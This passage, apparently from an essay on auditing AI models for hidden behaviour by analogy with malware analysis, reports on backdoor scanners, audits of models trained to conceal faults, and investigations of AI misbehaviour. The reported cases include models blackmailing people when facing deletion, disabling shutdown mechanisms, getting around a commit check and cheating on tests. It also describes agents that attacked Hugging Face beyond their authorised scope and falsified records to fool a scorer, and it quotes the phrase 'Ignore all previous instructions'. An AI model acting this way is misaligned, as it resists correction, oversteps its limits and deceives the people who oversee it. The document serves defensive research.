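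These models are much larger than those in the tests on weights, but Minder and colleagues warn that they may be unrealistically easy test cases. In each case, nearly all the fine-tuning examples had something in common, so the model could learn to represent that shared feature, such as baking, all the time. Mixing in ordinary text removed most of the trace, although it sometimes made the model learn what it was meant to learn less well. A company's fine-tuning normally covers many subjects at once, so a hidden behaviour learned along the way might not leave such a clear trace.

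The warning applies to much of the research in this area, because researchers usually test their methods on models they have fine-tuned for one narrow purpose.

### Making a model reproduce its trigger

Malware analysts often run a packed program so that it will decrypt itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to use a model's memory similarly. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so they may repeat some of them. The Microsoft team's scanner searches for a trigger in three steps:

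1. It prompts the model to produce text that it has memorised.
2. It picks out short pieces of this text that might be triggers.
3. It adds each piece to an input and measures the effect, because a real trigger changes the model's attention and its output probabilities in characteristic ways. It then returns a ranked list.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner needs no further training and no prior knowledge of the backdoor. It also doesn't need a clean version of the model for comparison, but it does need the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company keeps private.

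According to Khilar's summary, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors. AI News adds that it found working triggers for most of the models that had learned to write insecure code. The Biggish's *Microsoft scanner detects LLM backdoors via three behavioral signals, low false positives* reports that the models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Earlier searches did much worse. In a competition Khilar cites, gradient-based methods recovered about 16 percent of the triggers, no better than choosing sentences at random.

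The first step might fail if the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a Harry Potter title, was too calm in tone to have activated it. The experiment used one way of generating text, while the whole scanner tries 510, so it didn't test the whole scanner. But the result does support Bullwinkel and colleagues' acknowledgement that the scanner is limited by being designed for fixed triggers.

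Even when researchers know the trigger, they may not know which parts of the model carry out the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined this in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a certain sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that separate a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features showed almost perfectly whether the trigger was present but didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features could prevent the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger. An auditor who disables the part that recognises a trigger should therefore test the model again before assuming the backdoor is gone.

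### How often would a clean model raise the alarm?

Anyone who wants to screen thousands of models needs to know how often a method accuses a clean one. The evidence on this is thin:

| Method | Size of models tested (parameters) | Clean models needed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar's trigger search | about 360 million | the original and about five others | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Weight Oracles | about 2,000 | none | 20% |
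| Minder and colleagues' comparison | 1 to 32 billion | the original | no clean models among the 33 |
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion | none | 0 of 13 clean models |

AI News reports that Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish the real false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5 percent chance of passing 13 in a row, because 0.8¹³ is about 0.055. Khilar's test used only six clean models, which is even weaker evidence. Before Khilar adjusted the method, it flagged two of those six because they had been trained slightly differently from the others.

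The false-alarm rate for Weight Oracles applies to a setting that detects 94 percent of standard backdoors. If backdoors were as rare as malicious files were on Hugging Face, this setting would produce over 500 false alarms for each backdoor it found.

A false alarm wastes much less time if the auditor can check it. Methods that output a possible trigger make this easier, because the auditor can put the trigger into a prompt and see what the model does, much as Marcus Hutchins tested WannaCry's domain check. An auditor who gets only a high suspicion score has no particular experiment to run and still has nearly all the investigation to do.

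### Investigating a whole model

Many hidden behaviours have no secret phrase. A model might quietly favour one country in political discussions, for instance. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic held an auditing game to test whether people could uncover this kind of behaviour. They used a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and which they had trained to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model with various auditing tools, without being told what to look for, and three found the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and also mentions a game about models that deliberately performed badly on tests, in which talking to the models was not enough to identify them.

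People who know the answer can't play the same game again, so it is hard to compare tools this way. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. All are versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour.

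The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It had 16 attempts at each model with each tool. The table shows some of the average results:

| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
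| Continuing an answer from given words, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change how the investigator questions the model. Language models normally answer as an assistant, and they learn to hide things mostly in this role. One tool has the model continue text outside any conversation, another has it write what the user might say next, and the third supplies the first words of the model's answer. With automatic prompts, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time.

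The investigator rarely discovered through chat that one model was always positive to Anthropic's researchers, and no tool that examined the model's activations helped. When the model had to write users' messages, however, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared the model's feedback to people from different companies and found the favouritism. With the tool that made the model write users' messages, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

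Interpretability tools were less useful overall. They included sparse autoencoders and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe activations in words. Their effect depended on how the model had learned its hidden behaviour. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. They made almost no difference when a model had learned from example conversations. In the groups with the most effective training against confessing, the tools reduced the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

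One exception was a model that criticised proposed laws on AI. The investigator found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts through chat. The number rose to 8 with sparse autoencoders, which revealed features connected with regulation and criticism of governments, and to 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the tools with automatic prompts raised it to 15 without examining the activations.

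The honesty tool is a simple case of the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. This was one test of one way to find an honesty direction, so it doesn't rule out representation engineering, but an auditor can't treat a confession obtained this way as evidence.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. One reason was that the investigator often didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the attempts where it had a tool for making the suspect model continue raw text, it never used it. It also failed to understand some of the evidence it had. One suspect model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed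 features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and didn't check for cheating. This fits Stephen Casper's earlier argument that finding a hypothesis about a network is harder than testing one, since the investigator missed the right hypothesis even with a strong clue.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might do better. But its average success on the hardest group was only 22.2 percent, even though the test gave it ten guesses and the information that there was something to find. The models it examined also had narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier than real cases. Since all 56 had a planted behaviour, the results don't show how often the investigator would report one in a clean model.

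Sheshadri and colleagues found one problem that nobody had planted. They had a language model check 11,060 transcripts of the investigations for anything unusual, and about a fifth contained invented user replies, which the model under investigation had added to the end of its own answer. Almost all of these came from models with one of the two kinds of training against confessing. About 11 percent of the examples in that training data had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers flagged for invented replies fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent. The fault was easy to notice because it was common, and the researchers could find its cause because they had the training data.

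## Can an investigation show why an AI system misbehaved?

The invented user replies had a simple cause in the training data. An action that looks deliberate is harder to explain. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on model forensics, gives the example of a model that deletes the code a company uses to monitor it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the system faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

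### Intent in malware and in models

A malware analyst works out what a sample does and rarely has to settle why it does it. Any intent belongs to the people who wrote the sample, and it can often remain unknown, as it did with WannaCry's domain check. But nobody writes a language model's actions in advance, so an investigator can't set aside the question of intent by attributing it to an author.

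The post divides harmful actions into misalignment, where the model knowingly goes against what the user intended, and mistakes, where it causes harm without realising it.

Words like "knew" can mislead, because a model may not have consistent beliefs. For example, one circuit might drive an action while another represents it as wrong. The post therefore uses "motivation" only to mean a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many situations. A model is lazy in this sense if it takes more shortcuts when a task involves more work, whether or not it feels anything.

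### Alarming actions with ordinary causes

The post lists ten cases in which a closer look produced a less alarming explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite being instructed not to, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the models stopped disabling the mechanism.

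In another case, Anthropic planted false and defamatory claims about itself in the web search results that Claude Opus 4.5 received, and the model made up different results. Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attempt to control a model through text it reads. The model had been trained to ignore such attempts.

In another, less reassuring case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a test where it faced deletion. Its prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate of blackmail fell from 86 to 18 percent. The instruction therefore explains most of the blackmail, but something else must explain the rest.

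The researchers chose these cases to show that benign explanations exist, so the list can't show how common they are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached the opposite conclusion about models that cheated in its own tests. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment, because the models were aware that users didn't intend it and cheated anyway. Either conclusion needs good evidence, but Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception and similar behaviour rely on vague concepts and do too little to test causes experimentally.

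### From written reasoning to experiments

The research paper *Model Incrimination* uses a two-step procedure. The investigator first reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, and collects possible explanations for the behaviour. Then the investigator changes the prompt or the environment and checks whether the behaviour changes as each explanation predicts. The written reasoning doesn't have to be accurate, because it only supplies hypotheses to test. Nobody knows the true reason for the model's action, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

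Itay Yona recommends much the same approach to software, but a prompt is harder to change cleanly than a program's input. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review revealing that the main client used the company's product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in 65 percent of runs. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance with something mundane, the model never raised concerns.

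The model's output included many reasons, such as the law, the investors' interests and human rights. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35 percent. This effect was about three times that of any other single change, although ethics was not the most common reason in the output. When the content stayed the same but the recipient changed, the model warned the company's board in 88 percent of runs, a reporter in 29 percent and a regulator in 23 percent. If ethics alone had determined whether the model sent a warning, the three rates would presumably have been about equal.

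Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate noticeably once Aditya and Gerson had removed several other factors. An investigator who tested only the country would have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter. Researchers make the same mistake when they remove one component of a network and the others compensate.

### The blocked commit

The post's most detailed example concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model. The researchers asked it to set up a type checker that would run automatically before every commit (a saved change to the project), add a marker file, and commit that file. The project already contained many type errors, so the new checker blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by committing the file without fixing them. It worked around the checker in 13 percent of runs.

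The model's chain of thought often contained remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's. These suggested several explanations, which the researchers tested by asking first whether the workaround was intentional and then whether the model knew that the user would disapprove.

| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
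|---|---|---|
| The model avoids work | With fewer errors to fix, it uses the workaround less often | Confirmed |
| It wrongly believes it should leave the errors alone | If the researchers describe the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| It knows the user would disapprove | After a workaround, it more often chooses a narrow review that won't reveal what it did | No sign of this |

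The evidence for laziness is good because the rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell. A confused model would be unlikely to show this pattern. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

They were much less confident about the second half of this conclusion and wrote that they "could easily be wrong". The model might have recognised the review as a test, or found the choice confusing. It might also have known that the user would object but been unwilling to hide what it had done.

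Another model's behavior shows that this last possibility is realistic. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 attempts by rewriting its solution to pass that test. In 70 of the 83, it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. A model can evidently break a rule openly, so investigators can infer little from the lack of a cover-up about whether Kimi K2 Thinking expected the user to object.

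It might be more useful to test whether a model behaves better when someone could stop it. Some of the tasks given to Kimi K3 included a "guardian cue" (in criminology, a guardian is someone whose presence discourages an offence). The model cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the cue and in 26 of 60 with it. This suggests that the model is somewhat sensitive to disapproval, although the cue may just have reminded it of the rule. Asking the model directly would not have helped, since it never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas.

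### Finding a cause among the activations

All of these experiments treat the model as a closed box. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for causes inside a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave in other ways. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, and looked for the features that had caused the difference.

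The obvious test is to reset one feature at a time to its average strength and see whether the misaligned answer becomes less likely. But a sparse autoencoder of the kind they use has about two million features, so this would take far too many runs. They estimate the effect instead. In simplified form, the score for one feature is

score = −g × (v − v̄)

Here v is the feature's strength on this prompt and v̄ is its average strength over many texts. The gradient g is the change in the answer's loss when the feature's strength rises by 1, and a lower loss means a more likely answer. If g is −0.2, v is 3 and v̄ is 1, the score is 0.4, so resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4. A feature with the same gradient but only average strength scores 0, because strengthening it would promote the answer but it is no stronger than usual on this prompt. Dupre la Tour and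 Mossing subtract the score for the acceptable answer and average the differences over all the pairs.

The researchers then tested the 100 highest-scoring features by strengthening them in a well-behaved model or suppressing them in the misaligned one. They needed this test because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so the estimate may be inaccurate. For many of the features, the intervention changed how often the model misbehaved.

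The researchers repeated the analysis on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and the same feature ranked highest. They called it the "provocative" feature because it responds to heated political writing and is associated with words like "outrage" and "unacceptable". Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53 percent and undesirable endorsements by 40 percent. An investigator looking only at the answers would probably not have connected these two faults.

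This is good evidence of a cause, and it gives a developer something specific to monitor or suppress. But it doesn't show whether either model knew that its answers went against the user's wishes.

### Tools that didn't help

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reading a model's activations helps an investigator predict what the model will do. Its automated system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. A language model then investigates each case by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a mistake in code for generating random numbers, and the experiments suggested that the function's input names had caused the error.

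This gave Karvonen and colleagues thousands of questions with measured answers, such as whether renaming those inputs would prevent the mistake. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the answers from the transcript, the record of what the target model had received and written. Sometimes it could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three model families.

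The tools did produce relevant information. For the random-number mistake, one tool's output indicated that the model was probably generating a whole number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped Claude find the right explanation. In other cases the tools missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. Their output usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never described one as leading to the other.

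The behaviours in this test were mostly simple, and a representation of something like deception might be easier to recognise. Karvonen and colleagues still don't find the result encouraging. Anthropic uses similar tools to support claims about what a model believed, for example that it considered a way around its permissions legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a belief is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions without it, and that the tools provide limited evidence for that. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive.

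Their result is compatible with OpenAI's, because Claude could only read activations, while Dupre la Tour and Mossing also changed them and measured what happened. It also agrees with the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which better ways of questioning a model usually helped more than looking at its activations. For now, an investigator with limited time should probably begin with the transcript and then run experiments.

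### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to explain an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks. In each task, an AI agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

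According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated its key findings, while the research organisations METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. The behaviour assessment was the new part of an otherwise conventional investigation, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

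The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in total. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. They found the exact action that had sent 93 of them and identified a likely sender for another 6. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

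The evidence changed the explanation of the attack. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* recounts that OpenAI's first statement described models seeking the solutions to their tasks. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

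An AI system tagged every motive that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The percentages are therefore much less certain than the general finding about the scorer.

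The agents also knew that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Under the post's definition, this is misalignment rather than a mistake. In a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. They also searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

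The agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks, but rarely how to deceive people. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, an agent falsified the record of its own actions. The known cases were small tests of methods for fooling the scorer, but the investigators can't rule out subtler falsifications. An agent may be able to tamper with a log on a computer it has broken into, so investigators can't assume the log is accurate.

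### How confident were the investigators?

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and say they understand this incident less well than simpler ones. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

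The investigators' account changed as they received more data. On their first two visits to OpenAI, they worked with up to 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, and they discovered these only on the third visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts.

The biggest gap in the investigation is that the investigators couldn't experiment on the main model, an internal prototype that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators think the agents looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. This explanation is plausible and fits the transcripts, but testing it would have required running the same model on similar tasks that it could solve. The investigators had also agreed with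 OpenAI on a limited set of questions, which excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### What investigators need to keep

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that after the Hugging Face incident, METR urged companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Companies need good logging in place before anything goes wrong. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists, as a minimum, a transcript of everything the model received and did, and copies of the files it was working on. A company must also monitor its agents closely enough to notice an incident, without raising more false alarms than investigators can handle.

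Experiments require an environment in which the incident can happen again. A malware analyst can often recreate one with a single file and a sandbox. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its weights, its prompt, its tools, and often on live websites and other agents. Investigators could not let hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face again to study their behaviour. The post suggests that a language model could imitate the outside services, but the agents might notice the imitation and behave differently.

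Investigators also need reasoning that people can read. Future models may write out less of their reasoning, or do more of it in activations that never become text. Some researchers think this would be acceptable if a monitoring tool could still answer questions about the model accurately. According to the post, that wouldn't be enough, because investigators would still have to know which questions to ask. Without the agents' written reasoning, for example, few people would have thought to ask whether the agents were afraid of a nonexistent scorer.

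## Does the assurance that malware analysis gives carry over to AI models?

The investigators at OpenAI could explain an attack because it had already happened and left records. Assurance is harder because it concerns future behaviour on untried inputs. Malware analysts never have complete assurance either. In the 1980s, Fred Cohen proved that no program can recognise every virus without error, yet people rely on virus scanners every day. AI developers can hope for similarly useful assurance only if the conditions that make imperfect scanners good enough also hold for models.

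### Why there is no perfect virus detector

Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. A virus doesn't have to do any damage under this definition, and one of Cohen's examples compresses files to save space, with the user's permission.

In the proof, which also appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen supposes that someone has a perfect detector, D. For any program, D always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". A programmer could then write a program called CV that includes D and works like this:

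1. Run D on CV itself.
2. If D answers "not a virus", infect another program.
3. If D answers "virus", infect nothing.

If D classifies CV as "not a virus", CV infects a program, so it is a virus and D is wrong. If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. A perfect detector therefore can't exist.

Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that similar proofs rule out a perfect detector for any interesting kind of program behaviour, malicious or not, so the argument doesn't depend on the definition of a virus.

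### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program. As Evans points out, a detector could be wrong about CV and still be right nearly all the time. Companies that sell virus scanners have to choose between annoying their customers with false alarms and missing real viruses.

Analysts can also ask an easier question. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen’s Impossibility Result*, describe a kind of risk assessment, related to virus detection, that a procedure can always complete for a large class of program behaviours. But a narrower question isn't always an easy one. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis considered a scanner that only has to recognise the mutations of one known virus, of limited length. He invented a virus that carries a logical formula, a counter and a flag. Each new copy uses the counter to try another combination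 of true and false in the formula, and sets the flag if the formula comes out true. For the formula "(A or B) and not A", the copies would do this:

| Counter | A | B | Formula | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | not set |
| 1 | true | false | false | not set |
| 2 | false | true | true | set |
| 3 | true | true | false | set |

A file with the flag set is a descendant of the virus only if some combination of true and false values for the letters makes the formula true. A scanner that always identified such files correctly would also solve satisfiability, a problem for which no known method is fast in every case. A formula with 100 letters has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

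In practice, a scanner could report every file that contains the virus's copying code, whatever the value of the flag. This method is fast and catches every descendant. It would also report some files that the virus could never have produced, but harmless programs rarely contain such code, so Spinellis thinks users would accept the method as "good enough".

The problem is slightly different for a neural network, which processes a prompt in a fixed number of steps and then stops. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so an auditor could in principle try them all, but this would take far too long. Evans makes a similar point about real computers, whose memory is finite. A computer with 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2¹³¹⁰⁷² states, far too many to check. If a model can write and run its own programs, Cohen's argument applies to those programs too.

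### Defending against a backdoor

Even an auditor who has a model's weights, and so can do more than try inputs, cannot efficiently find some planted backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this in 2022 using methods from cryptography, as Christiano, Hilton and colleagues report in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024).

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, therefore study a different task. Their defender doesn't have to find a trigger in advance, only to recognise it when it arrives. They describe this as a game, which might go as follows for a spam filter:

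1. The attacker chooses a source of emails and a filter to sort them.
2. A random draw from these emails selects the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a second filter that gives the opposite answer for the trigger. It may differ from the first filter on at most a small share, ε, of all emails.
4. The defender receives either the first filter with a random email, or the second filter with the trigger, and has to say which.

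The defender can inspect the filter completely. The random draw matters because an attacker who could choose the trigger could easily make the two cases indistinguishable.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on ε and on how flexible the filters are. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of emails that the available filters can sort in every possible way. Up to a constant factor, the defender's best achievable error rate is

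VC dimension × ε

with a maximum of one half, which anyone can achieve by guessing. For filters with a VC dimension of 1,000, a backdoor that affects one email in a million gives a product of 0.001, so the defender nearly always wins. If it affects one email in a thousand, the product is 1, and the defender may do no better than guess.

To achieve this, the defender runs the suspect filter on a small random sample of emails, trains a new filter on the results, and applies it to the email in question. The sample will probably contain no emails that the attacker's change affects, so the new filter will tend to give the original filter's answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the new filters classify the email differently from the suspect one.

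This can take far too long. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for circuits in general, a class that includes most practical computations. The attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no fast method can distinguish it from another scrambled circuit with the same behaviour. A fast defender can then do barely better than chance, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

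Some simpler programs are much easier to defend. A decision tree reaches an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible end points and the inputs are random. An end point 40 questions deep receives only 1 input in 2⁴⁰, so the chance that a random input reaches any end point that deep is at most about one in a billion. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at least that deep in the altered tree or replace something equally deep in the original. The defender can therefore trace the one suspicious input and flag it if its path is unusually long. Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence because it looks at how the program computes an answer and needs no other inputs.

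Interpretability researchers would like to have this kind of defence, but it may not be easy to extend to AI models. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that affects exactly one input, although nothing inside the formula looks rare. On random inputs, each part of the formula receives every possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. An obviously rare part appears only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form. Decompilers do similar rewriting when they simplify code, but nobody knows how to do it reliably for a trained network.

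Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates during training and stops when it detects that training is over. The comparison is imperfect because the "trigger" in deceptive alignment isn't chosen at random. They think training replacement models is an unsatisfying defence, since similar training produced the deceptive model. But they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network as scrambled as their worst case, though it could well produce one that is hard to read.

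### Does striking behaviour always have an explanation?

A mechanistic defence can work only if a network's unusual behaviour has a cause that someone could identify. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) proposes a mathematical version of this assumption. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 percent, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't prove it.

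ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, which turn each input into a different output. Suppose a circuit has 30-bit inputs and outputs. About a million of the inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should do so. The probability that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

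A circuit that flips every bit never turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten zeros, because those zeros become ones. That explanation is short, and ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program could check. The program may make mistakes, but it should reject every explanation offered for 99 percent of random circuits.

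ARC regards a trained network's good performance as a coincidence of this kind, because a network with random weights would do far worse. ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable, and change direction, if the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up, argues that with one extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, so it may be a bolder claim than it seems.

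Even if the conjecture is true, it would be of limited help to an auditor. It would guarantee that an explanation exists and that a program could check it, but not that anyone could find the explanation in a reasonable time or understand it. It also covers only extreme coincidences. Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the backdoor game, gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and that each have a 1 percent chance of happening. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should happen by chance. In a network with billions of weights, many small oddities could presumably be accidents too.

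### Samples, updates and tolerable losses

Virus scanners work well enough because analysts have many samples of known malware and can distribute updates quickly. It also helps that most missed viruses do limited damage, and that people can isolate suspicious programs and often check where software came from.

Spinellis describes scanners that look for thousands of known viruses. These scanners are useful because attackers reuse and modify their code. Auditors of AI models have far fewer examples of hidden behaviour, and researchers planted most of those themselves, including all 56 models in AuditBench. The malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face contained ordinary malicious code, so they are more useful to malware analysts than to auditors. Nobody yet knows whether real hidden behaviours would resemble one another closely enough for scanners to detect them by signature.

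One kind of attack, the jailbreak, is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and samples of it are plentiful. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) mentions bloggers who maintain lists of working jailbreaks. But having samples hasn't always led to quick fixes. According to the paper, users could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024, by writing "Ignore all previous instructions".

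A company that runs its own model can replace it for all users at once, which is faster than updating a malware scanner on millions of computers. But the company first needs a repair that works, and it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Repairs to a model can be superficial. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave an example in a 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. Researchers had edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it gave directions there by train. But the edit had added a stronger signal for Rome without removing the original fact, so the model would say Barack Obama was born in Rome if the user had first mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower. Nanda thinks that methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge generally suppress it in a similar way, and that someone with the weights can easily undo the suppression.

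With ordinary malware, removing more than necessary sometimes avoids this problem. Cohen suggests deleting every file written after a certain date, which also removes any virus that arrived later. A developer can similarly go back to a checkpoint from before a fault appeared, if anyone knows when that was.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a miss does. If each infection loses a company a day's work, a scanner that catches 90 percent of viruses prevents nine of every ten lost days. The same scanner gives little assurance if a single miss could be catastrophic. Williams-King and colleagues use software engineering to show what higher standards cost. Typical professional software has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines of code. NASA spends about 30 million dollars a year on one program of 400,000 lines to keep the rate at 0.01. That is about 4 bugs in the whole program, compared with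 at least 6,000 at the usual rate. Even so, space missions still sometimes fail because of software.

Imperfect detection may be acceptable for many uses of AI models, as it is for office computers. A chatbot that occasionally recommends the wrong restaurant, for example, doesn't need to meet NASA's standards. Imperfect detection is much harder to justify for a model that controls other systems or helps to train its successors.

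### Containment

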